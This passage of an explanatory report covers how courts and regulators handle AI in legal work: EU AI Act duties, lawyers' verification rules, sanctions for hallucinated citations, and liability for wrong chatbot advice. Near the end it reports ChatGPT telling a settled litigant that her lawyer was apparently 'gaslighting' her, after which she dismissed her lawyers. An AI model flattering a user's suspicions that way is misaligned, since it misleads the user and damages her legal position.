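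The company that supplies a high-risk system carries most of the duties. It must manage known risks, test the system against measures chosen in advance, keep technical documentation, design the system so that a person can oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions. If the company trains a model, the data must reflect the place and setting where the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. This could prevent a vendor that sells a legal tool to courts in Luxembourg from relying only on French material.

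The court has duties too. It must follow the instructions for using the system, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. People must be told when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These last two duties address the problem of litigants not knowing that AI was involved.

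The protection is limited because the supplier of a judicial tool normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside examiner. The supplier can also conclude that its product is not high-risk if, for example, the product only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A supplier might describe a drafting assistant this way, although small edits can change a judgment's meaning. The supplier must register the product and document its conclusion, which a regulator could then challenge.

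General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because the classification depends on the supplier's intended use, and no one markets an ordinary chatbot for judges' legal research. Under the Act, an organization that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal research might therefore have to meet requirements written for software companies. It is much less clear how the Act would apply when a single clerk opens a chatbot in a browser, as happened in Mississippi.

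The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for this category of system. Courts and suppliers should check the date in the amended Act, because many guides and older copies of the text still give August 2026. Under the 2024 text, systems that public authorities already use before the duties start have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

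## What lawyers are professionally required to check

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, no matter who or what wrote the first draft. This principle is much older than chatbots, and most of the AI guidance that courts and bar associations have issued since 2023 applies it unchanged. Lawyers clearly must not cite a case that doesn't exist, but it is much less clear how they should find a controlling case that the AI left out.

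### The duties behind a signature

Almost all American states model their professional rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's (ABA) rules. The duty of competence requires lawyers to have the knowledge, skill and preparation that a case reasonably needs, and the ABA's commentary extends this duty to understanding the benefits and risks of technology. The duty of supervision requires partners and managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that junior lawyers, assistants and outside suppliers work to the same standards.

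The duty of candor forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law or fact to a court. It also requires a lawyer to cite any binding authority they know to be directly against their client if the other side has not cited it.

The word "knowingly" leaves a gap, because a lawyer who copies an invented case from a chatbot may believe it is real. Signature rules fill most of that gap. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel penalized the lawyers in *Mata* under this rule. New York's state courts have a similar rule, which *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) describes from a Manhattan trial judge's perspective. The state rule also applies to people who represent themselves. In May 2026, a New York appeals court fined a self-represented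 litigant $250 for citing one nonexistent case.

Regulators are now extending the duty of supervision to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports a draft opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a separate guideline on agents. The association's delegates approved the guidelines on 31 October.

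### ABA Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ABA published Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI. The opinion isn't binding on its own, but state bars draw on it, and Mississippi's copied some of it word for word. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and may rely on someone with more expertise for this. They must also check the tool's output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require.

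Lighter checking may be enough for a tool designed for legal practice or for a narrow task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts. If the lawyer first checks the summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and finds them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the other contracts.

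The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) calls this guidance wrong. A lawyer who has never seen a familiar research tool invent a case might check its results less carefully, and then cite the first case it invents in a filing. The tool may also have changed since the lawyer last tested it. The ABA's own opinion calls AI a rapidly moving target and cites the Stanford study of hallucinations in legal research tools.

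The opinion treats court papers separately, which weakens the example of the invented case. Before filing anything, a lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority. The lighter standard therefore matters mostly for work that no court sees, such as advice to a client, but no opponent or judge will catch a mistake in that work.

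The criticism of the contract example is stronger because the ABA doesn't specify how many contracts to check or how to choose them. If a tool gets one summary in twenty wrong, a lawyer who checks 30 summaries at random would find no errors about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). In a set of 500 contracts, the lawyer would then rely on about two dozen wrong summaries, any of which could omit or misstate the most important clause.

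Testing on samples is still reasonable for some tasks. American courts have relied on such tests for over a decade to accept software that finds relevant documents in large collections. Williams explains in *From Process to Evidence* that this works because the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Summaries of a fixed set of contracts come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Legal research does not, because one invented case in a brief is a serious failure even if the tool is right 99% of the time.

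### New rules in New York, Florida and California

Three large states changed or proposed to change their rules in 2026. They differ in how much a lawyer has to check.

| Rule | What the filer must ensure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, model rule under Part 161 | The paper contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material | In effect since 1 June, only before judges who adopt it |
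| Florida, rule 2.515(d)(2) | The authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | In effect since 15 June |
| California, Senate Bill 574 | The lawyer has personally verified every citation | Law from 1 January 2027 |
| California, comment on the candor rule | No authority is fabricated, misstated or out of context | Proposal, open for comment until 12 January 2027 |

Part 161 is a short policy statement. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose it on filing, because the same duties apply to every paper. A judge who wants a specific rule may adopt the model rule. Under that rule, filers who use AI must understand the tool's limits and review the paper carefully, and their signature certifies that they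 have done so. Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* notes that the policy, as first proposed, left courts free to ask about AI use later.

Lebovits notes that Part 161 defines AI broadly but does not define "AI tool". It is therefore unclear whether the rule covers a lawyer who takes an invented case from the AI summary at the top of a search page.

Florida's rule covers every filing, whether or not AI was used. According to the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), several of the state's judicial circuits had made their own rules on disclosing AI use and certifying accuracy. The court wanted one statewide standard, so it barred lower courts from imposing such requirements. Penalties for a false citation range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, and the filer must have a chance to be heard first.

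Under the Florida rule, anyone who signs a document represents that there are good grounds for it "to the best of" their knowledge and belief, but the new clause on citations has no such qualification. If the clause is read literally, a lawyer who cites an invented case breaches it even after an honest and careful check, although judges may still choose not to punish that. It is less clear whether a real case is "accurately cited" when the name and page are right but the case doesn't support the point.

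California's Senate Bill 574 has the strictest requirements. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the bill forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI or to file any paper containing a citation they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight interprets the citation rule as covering every citation, including one from a colleague or an old brief. It adds that verification may mean confirming that an authority exists, supports the point and is still good law.

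California's existing candor rule forbids lawyers from knowingly misquoting an authority or citing an overruled one, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The State Bar of California's proposed comment would add a duty to verify authorities before filing, so a lawyer could no longer defend an error as an honest mistake.

The State Bar of California has also narrowed its proposed duty to verify AI output. The first version of its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, would have required lawyers to independently review and verify any output of the technology they use, which, read literally, includes spelling suggestions. In June the State Bar replaced this with a duty to exercise professional judgment about inputs and outputs, but kept verification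 mandatory for legal citations, including those in letters to clients and other parties. Its *Public Comment* page lists the AI proposals as open for comment again, so none of them is in force yet.

A lawyer with cases in all three states has to follow different rules in each. In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework within the ABA's model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

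### England and Germany

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), in which two High Court judges, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson, dealt with two unrelated cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's housing claim. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had not checked it.

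The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, as it does to one who relies on a trainee's work. The judges found it extraordinary that a solicitor had depended on his own client for legal research. They also held that written guidance is not enough, and that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it.

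The possible penalties they list range from a public admonition to contempt of court proceedings, and include costs orders, striking out the case and referral to a regulator. In the worst cases, a judge can refer the lawyer to the police. Deliberately putting false material before a court to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

The lawyers' actual penalties were much milder. An earlier judge had ordered the trainee barrister and the law center that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Sharp and Johnson found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, since she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and denied it. They decided against starting proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were open questions about her supervision. They referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators, and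 warned that their leniency toward her was not a precedent.

In Germany's civil-law system, the codes are the main source of law and scholarly commentary carries considerable weight. In July 2025 the local court in Cologne found that a lawyer's brief in a family case cited invented references, including a nonexistent book, and inferred that the lawyer had used AI. The court held that this breached the federal statute on lawyers, which forbids them to spread falsehoods deliberately. It told the lawyer not to do it again but imposed no fine. Like the American candor rule, the statute may not cover a lawyer who never looked up the references, because that lawyer may not have known they were false.

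### How courts set the penalty

Lebovits writes that judges usually consider whether the lawyer shows remorse and corrects the error promptly, and whether the lawyer repeats it after a warning or disrupts the case. A lawyer can therefore break the rules without paying a fine. In a Delaware federal case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached their professional duties over AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who practises in the court's own district and works with lawyers from elsewhere. He had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

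In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 federal case in Mississippi, the judge removed lawyers after learning that both sides had used AI (Amir, 2026, *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*). When both sides make the same mistake, neither can reliably check the other. One law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer there still filed hallucinated material and had to take courses on AI tools. Williams also cites *Withers* when warning about using a tool fine-tuned for one state's law to draft filings in another.

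Courts impose the harshest penalties for repeated false citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in Manhattan, entered a default judgment in February 2026 against a client whose lawyer kept filing false citations after warnings. Some were in documents meant to explain the earlier ones. The lawyer had checked his citations with other AI tools. The client lost the case without a decision on the merits and would have to sue the lawyer for negligence to recover the loss.

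Other 2026 decisions vary widely. After a lawyer cited seven hallucinated authorities in two cases, the Supreme Court of Connecticut ordered extra training, a compliance report and a $1,000 donation, with another $1,000 from his firm. A New York trial court assumed that AI had fabricated one quotation in a brief and imposed no sanction. Lebovits worries that case-by-case responses can lead to uneven treatment, but also asks whether public humiliation is necessary when correction and education would protect the court.

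A fixed fine per false citation would be more predictable, but it would penalize a lawyer who defends a false citation for months no more than one who withdraws it the same day. Judges have good reason to set lower penalties for prompt corrections, because this encourages lawyers to admit the error before anyone relies on the false case.

Lawyers can face professional discipline separately from any court sanction. In July 2026, a California disciplinary judge said she would not refer a lawyer accused of citing nonexistent cases to an alternative program because she doubted there could be any grounds for it, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports.

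### Three checks and the tools that perform them

A lawyer has to confirm that a cited source exists, supports the point, and is still good law. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, for example, exists and supports the "undue burden" test, but the Supreme Court has overruled it, so a lawyer who made only the first two checks would present that test as current law.

| Check | Free option | Commercial option |
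|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Citation Lookup on CourtListener | Westlaw, Lexis |
| It supports the point | Reading the judgment, if a free copy is available | Reading the judgment; AI checkers can flag possible problems |
| It is still good law | No complete free tool yet | KeyCite on Westlaw, Shepard's on Lexis |

The easiest check to automate is whether a cited case exists. CourtListener's lookup page takes one citation at a time, while its developer interface can check all the citations in a brief against a database of more than 18 million, according to Hicks. CourtListener lacks some genuine cases, so a missing result does not prove that a case is fake.

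A search that finds the case can also mislead. When Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his opinion in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text into their databases, including links to other fake cases, then removed it within days. UNC Law Library reports that both companies now put a warning on judgments that discuss suspected fake authorities. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had marked 889 such judgments and Westlaw 797. Both services have occasionally linked a fake case name to the real case with the same volume and page numbers, so a lawyer also needs to check that the name matches.

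Lawyers still have to read the cases cited in a brief to see whether they support the point, even if an AI checker finds nothing wrong. Checkers can help lawyers decide which citations to read first, but in the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 missed 16% of the planted errors and most of its warnings were false alarms.

The third check needs a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. Commercial citators have existed for decades but require paid subscriptions. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, is building a free one with the help of more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until it is ready, people without a subscription have no equally convenient option, but they can find some problems by searching for later cases that mention the decision.

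Even a citation that passes all three checks may come from the wrong court. Lebovits therefore recommends a fuller review, like the one law journal editors do, that also covers whether the authority applies and is controlling, whether quotations are exact, and whether the words come from the majority or a dissent. These questions largely match the five tests Taranukhin and Shwartz propose.

### Whether checking the output is enough

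The case for relying on review is that most of the lawyers courts have punished skipped its simplest step. Looking up every citation would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata*, and opening the cited cases would have exposed the false quotations in *Farris*. Human assistants also make mistakes, as Lebovits points out, and courts have always held the person who signs the filing responsible for them. If the AI omits a case, the other side has a strong incentive to cite it.

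Williams objects that reviewing a text cannot reveal what it omits, and that finding an omission means redoing the research. A lawyer could read every cited case, certify the brief in good faith and still mislead the court about the law. The candor rule would not necessarily prevent this either, since it requires lawyers to disclose only the adverse authority they know about.

A signature also shows only that a review took place, not how well the lawyer did it. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* describes a New York lawyer in the *Ader* case who said he had verified the AI's results but must have missed some errors. Experiments have not measured how often practising lawyers miss such errors, so the rate is unknown.

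Checking citations does not catch every fault. Hicks reports research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case well would notice these errors.

Williams is right about omissions, but that doesn't mean a lawyer has to repeat all of the AI's work. The New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with their own. A short search done before reading the AI's answer may find a case the AI missed, and so may checking a citator's list of later decisions. Neither method is certain to work. The AI and the lawyer's own search are likely to miss some of the same cases, because both may overlook a case that uses unusual terms for the issue.

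How much extra research is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Williams lists several alternatives for when full verification would cost too much, including declining the task, doing it without AI, or using AI only for the parts a lawyer can check. A lawyer may also check what is practical and accept the remaining risk, though this could still lead to liability. This approach may be sensible for a routine letter, but if an appeal depends on one disputed rule, a lawyer who has not researched that rule independently has probably not done enough.

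Some critics think checking uses up most of the time AI saves. Williams calls this the verification-value paradox. It probably applies more to legal research than to drafting from documents the lawyer already knows, where reading the result is much quicker than writing it.

### Whether disclosure helps

Five New York trial judges on Lebovits's list require lawyers to state whether they used generative AI, although statewide policy is that courts should not require this. Justice Aaron Maslow in Brooklyn asks for the most detail. Lawyers who used AI must name the tool, identify the affected passages and certify that they have reviewed them. They must also alert him to hallucinations in the other side's papers.

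Such a rule can help a judge decide where to look. In *Farris*, the judges got that information by accident, from a file name. The rule may also remind a lawyer to check a draft just before filing it. A lawyer who has to identify the passages AI wrote also cannot easily claim later not to have known about them.

Lebovits has not adopted such a rule. He argues that a signature already certifies the paper, and that lawyers may not know when ordinary software contains AI. It is unclear whether a spell-checker counts as AI, and courts would have to decide how to treat someone who accidentally failed to disclose its use. A certificate that satisfies one judge may not satisfy another in the same city.

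Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If most filings carry the same notice, judges can no longer use it to decide which ones need a closer look. Disclosure depends on lawyers being honest, so it is least likely to expose those who hide their AI use. There seems to be no study of whether courts with disclosure rules receive fewer false citations than those without.

Florida's approach of making every signer vouch for the citations seems better for this problem, because it also covers errors that did not come from AI and doesn't require anyone to define AI. Courts could make it easier to enforce by asking for a link to each authority, or a copy if there is no public version. A judge's clerk or an opponent without a Westlaw subscription could then read the cases.

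## Who is liable for wrong legal advice from AI

Suppose an employer in the invented province of Easton owes Nadia, a warehouse worker, $20,000 in overtime. Most contract claims in Easton expire after six years, but overtime claims expire after one. A chatbot gives the deadline as six years. Nadia sues after 14 months, and the court dismisses her case as too late.

Whether anyone has to compensate her depends mostly on who passed the answer on to her. If her law firm asked the chatbot, the firm or its insurer would very probably have to pay. If the answer came from a chatbot on the Easton labor office's website, she might recover her loss in some countries but nothing in others. If she asked a general-purpose chatbot at home, she would probably bear the loss herself.

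An AI system cannot itself be liable under English law because it is not a legal person, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its comments on a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce is an industry-led group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology. It released the final statement in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarizes the statement's main conclusion that victims can already rely on established law such as contract, negligence and misrepresentation. The statement does not bind any court, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out.

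### When a law firm relies on the answer

To win a negligence claim against her law firm, Nadia must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her loss, and how much she lost. The duty is easy to establish because a law firm owes one to every client.

A firm breaches its duty if its work falls below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer. Missing a filing deadline is one of the most familiar kinds of malpractice. Getting the date from a chatbot is no excuse, because the lawyer could have checked it in the statute within minutes.

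Causation is less certain. Nadia has to show that she would have sued in time if the firm had given her the right date. If she had already decided not to sue while she still worked there, the wrong advice may not have caused her loss. In many American states, she would also need to show that her employer could have paid a judgment.

Courts differ on how to value a lost lawsuit. English courts award a percentage of the claim's value that reflects the client's chance of winning, provided the chance was real. In *Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association* (1958), a widow whose solicitors had let her claim expire received £2,000 for a claim worth about £3,000. Most American states instead hold a "case within a case", in which clients must prove that they would more likely than not have won, and recover the full amount if they do.

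| Nadia's chance of winning the lost case | English approach | Most American states |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| 40% | $8,000 | Nothing |

### Whether a firm must test AI, or even use it

No general rule makes it negligent to use an AI tool without testing it first. If a lawyer uses an untested chatbot to find a legal deadline and then confirms it in the current statute, the client loses nothing. Testing matters more when the firm wants to rely on the chatbot's answer without checking the statute.

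A formula from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), helps show why. Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose reading the statute takes $50 of a lawyer's time and Nadia's claim is worth $14,000. Skipping the check is then reasonable only if the tool gets fewer than about 0.36% of such deadlines wrong (50 ÷ 14,000). To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, the firm would need the tool to answer about 840 test questions without a mistake. Few firms will run such a test, and reading the statute is much easier.

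The calculation changes for work that nobody can check in full, such as the contract summaries in the ABA's example. Testing the tool on a sample lets a firm explain why it trusted the rest, and without that explanation it would have little to say in its defense. English courts do not apply Hand's formula as such, but they also weigh the risk against the burden of avoiding it.

According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the taskforce concludes that professionals, including lawyers, may be liable for not using AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it.

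In some older cases, following the usual practice was no defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry had not adopted radios. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), the Privy Council found Hong Kong solicitors negligent for completing a property sale the way almost every local firm did, because that method carried an obvious and avoidable risk of fraud.

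But a radio reliably gave the tug information it lacked, while there is still little evidence that AI prevents legal errors. In the 2025 Vals AI comparison, AI products scored higher than lawyers for accuracy, but fewer of the lawyers' answers scored zero. Nadia would also have to prove that a suitable tool would have found the one-year limit. A claim like hers is more likely to succeed first in document review, where a firm that reads a million emails by hand may miss something that standard software would have found.

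### What insurers exclude and ask

A judgment against a firm is worth little if the firm cannot pay it. Only two American states, Oregon and Idaho, require lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice insurance, so a client elsewhere may win against an uninsured lawyer.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions cover, which includes malpractice insurance. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. If Nadia's firm had a policy with that wording, the insurer could refuse to pay for the missed deadline even if the chatbot played only a small part in it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released narrower exclusions for generative AI, but these are for general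 liability policies, which normally do not cover malpractice.

Most malpractice policies do not mention AI. This usually helps the client, because the policies cover negligent legal work however the lawyer did it. They commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so a firm could be insured for a client's lost claim but not for the penalty a judge imposes over a fake citation.

Insurers may ask on application forms which AI tools a firm uses, whether it has a written policy and who checks the output. A firm should describe what its lawyers actually do, because an American insurer may try to cancel the policy if the firm states that a lawyer verifies all AI output and this is untrue. Clients of English solicitors have more protection. The compulsory minimum insurance terms in force in 2025 did not let an insurer avoid paying a client because the firm had given wrong information on its form.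 They also allowed only a fixed list of exclusions, none of them for AI.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An organization that offers a chatbot to the public may be liable for the chatbot's answers, even to people who are not paying the organization for advice. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim about an air fare decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

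Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on flights, applied within a week and got no refund.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered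 the chatbot simply part of the website.

Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Nadia could cite the case if, for example, her trade union's chatbot had given her the wrong deadline, but it is a weak precedent. A small-claims tribunal decided it after a written hearing between a man without a lawyer and an airline employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a discussion list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling a low-level decision with only superficial analysis.

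The way Rivers calculated damages supports that criticism. He aimed to put Moffatt where he would have been without the false statement, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute in that case. Yet he awarded the difference between the full and the reduced fare, which is closer to making the airline keep the chatbot's promise. Air Canada could easily do that because it sets its own fares. A trade union cannot change the deadline for suing an employer, so it could only pay Nadia for the claim she lost.

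A clear warning beside the chatbot could also have changed the result. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable partly because he had no warning that the answer might be wrong. A court might decide differently if a user had just read that the chatbot makes mistakes about deadlines. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce's statement still supports the main point of *Moffatt*, since it concludes that a business cannot escape responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information.

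### When the wrong advice is official

People have more reason to trust the labor office than an airline on a question of law, but they may find it harder to recover anything from the office. Its officials cannot extend a deadline that the legislature has set, because their mistakes would then in effect amend the statute.

The leading American case, *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), involved outdated law. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him a limit that Congress had since changed. He worked extra hours and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the government can pay out only money that Congress has authorized. Suing for damages is no easier, since the statute that lets people sue the federal government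 for negligence excludes claims based on misrepresentation.

English law is somewhat more generous to people given wrong advice. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1997), a food safety officer visited a guest house kitchen, gave the owners detailed instructions for expensive building work that the law did not require, and threatened to close the business. The Court of Appeal held the council liable for the cost. A council that puts a general chatbot on its website is further from taking responsibility for one person's affairs, but it comes closer if the chatbot asks for the user's dates and calculates a deadline.

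A court can sometimes excuse the delay instead, which would be better for Nadia than damages because she could then pursue her employer. English employment tribunals have accepted late claims when it was not reasonably practicable to file on time. In *Jean Sorelle v Rybak* (1991), wrong advice from tribunal staff was a good enough reason. But the Court of Appeal held in *Dedman v British Building & Engineering Appliances* (1973) that a worker who files late because of his own adviser's mistake should seek compensation from the adviser. It is unclear which rule fits a commercial chatbot. If a tribunal treats the chatbot as an adviser, the worker loses the claim and has to seek compensation from a company whose terms may limit its liability to $100.

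Reliance on official advice works better as a defense against punishment. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after it told them they had the right to refuse. A New York shop owner who refused cash on the advice of the city's MyCity chatbot might have some defense to a fine. That defense would not help a worker whose employer took a share of the tips on the chatbot's advice.

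### Disclaimers and caps

If Nadia asked a general-purpose chatbot herself, the only obvious defendant is its developer, and the first obstacle is the contract she accepted when she signed up. In 2025, OpenAI's American consumer terms included a warning not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. They also limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit would be $240.

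Vendors of business software commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If Nadia's firm paid $3,000 a year for its research tool and had to pay her $14,000, the firm could recover at most $3,000 from the vendor, and only if the vendor had broken the contract. The contract may promise access to the tool without promising correct answers. A court or government department has more bargaining power than a small firm and can ask for a higher cap, an accuracy commitment or an indemnity (a promise to cover third-party claims).

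Courts do not enforce every term that limits liability. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 protects consumers against unfair terms. A court could find a $100 cap unfair in a product that charged users to calculate legal deadlines, but would have less reason to do so for a free general-purpose chatbot.

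*New statement on liability for AI harms*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that a claimant without a contract usually has to rely on negligence. English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took responsibility for the advice. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established liability for careless statements, but also showed that a disclaimer can prevent it. The House of Lords held that a bank that had wrongly vouched for a customer's finances did not have to pay, because it had given the reference "without responsibility".

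According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But a wrong deadline is foreseeable, since developers themselves warn that their models get facts wrong. The developer therefore has a stronger defense in arguing that it never accepted responsibility toward Nadia.

Proof can also be a problem. The taskforce warns of "liability gaps" where autonomous systems make decisions and nobody can establish what caused the harm, according to the Law Gazette. Nadia's case is simpler if she kept the conversation. Otherwise, she may be unable to prove what the chatbot told her, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

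### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends it to software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A court can presume some of this if, for example, the company withholds relevant evidence. A company cannot make a defective product safe just by adding a warning.

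These rules would still not help Nadia recover the $20,000. They cover death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss alone does not create liability. If losing the case made her clinically depressed, she could perhaps claim for treatment and for earnings lost through the illness. The directive compensates only individuals, so a law firm cannot use it to recover its own losses.

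It also says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A chatbot's wrong answer is information, but running software produced it, so lawyers can argue either side. Courts may first have to settle the point in a case about medical advice, where a wrong answer can cause physical injury.

The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Products already on the market before that date stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, still gives the original wording, "after 9 December", but a correction has changed it to "after December 8", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Reed Smith found that with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the rules into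 national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

A separate AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have been more relevant to financial loss. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in claims under national law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies before harm occurs and does not give someone like Nadia a claim for compensation.

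### Whether software is a product in the United States

American courts have long distinguished between a defective object and bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

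Later decisions differ on whether software counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a program that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

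Nadia's complaint about a wrong date resembles the one about the mushroom book. Her lawyers would do better to challenge the product's design, for instance by arguing that a safe product would have asked what kind of claim she had before giving a deadline. Even then, most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. The dispute over whether software is a product therefore matters much more to people physically harmed by a chatbot than to people who have lost a lawsuit.

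### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

American states generally forbid people from practicing law without a license. People can represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend who advises them and drafts their court papers may be breaking the law. In March 2026 an insurance company asked a federal court in Illinois to apply this rule to ChatGPT.

According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a dispute with the company over disability benefits in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts that she then gave ChatGPT the lawyer's reply and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. The chatbot's answer supported her suspicion. She dismissed her lawyers. Nippon alleges that she then used ChatGPT to write more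 than 60 filings in two lawsuits, and that these filings contained one fabricated citation.

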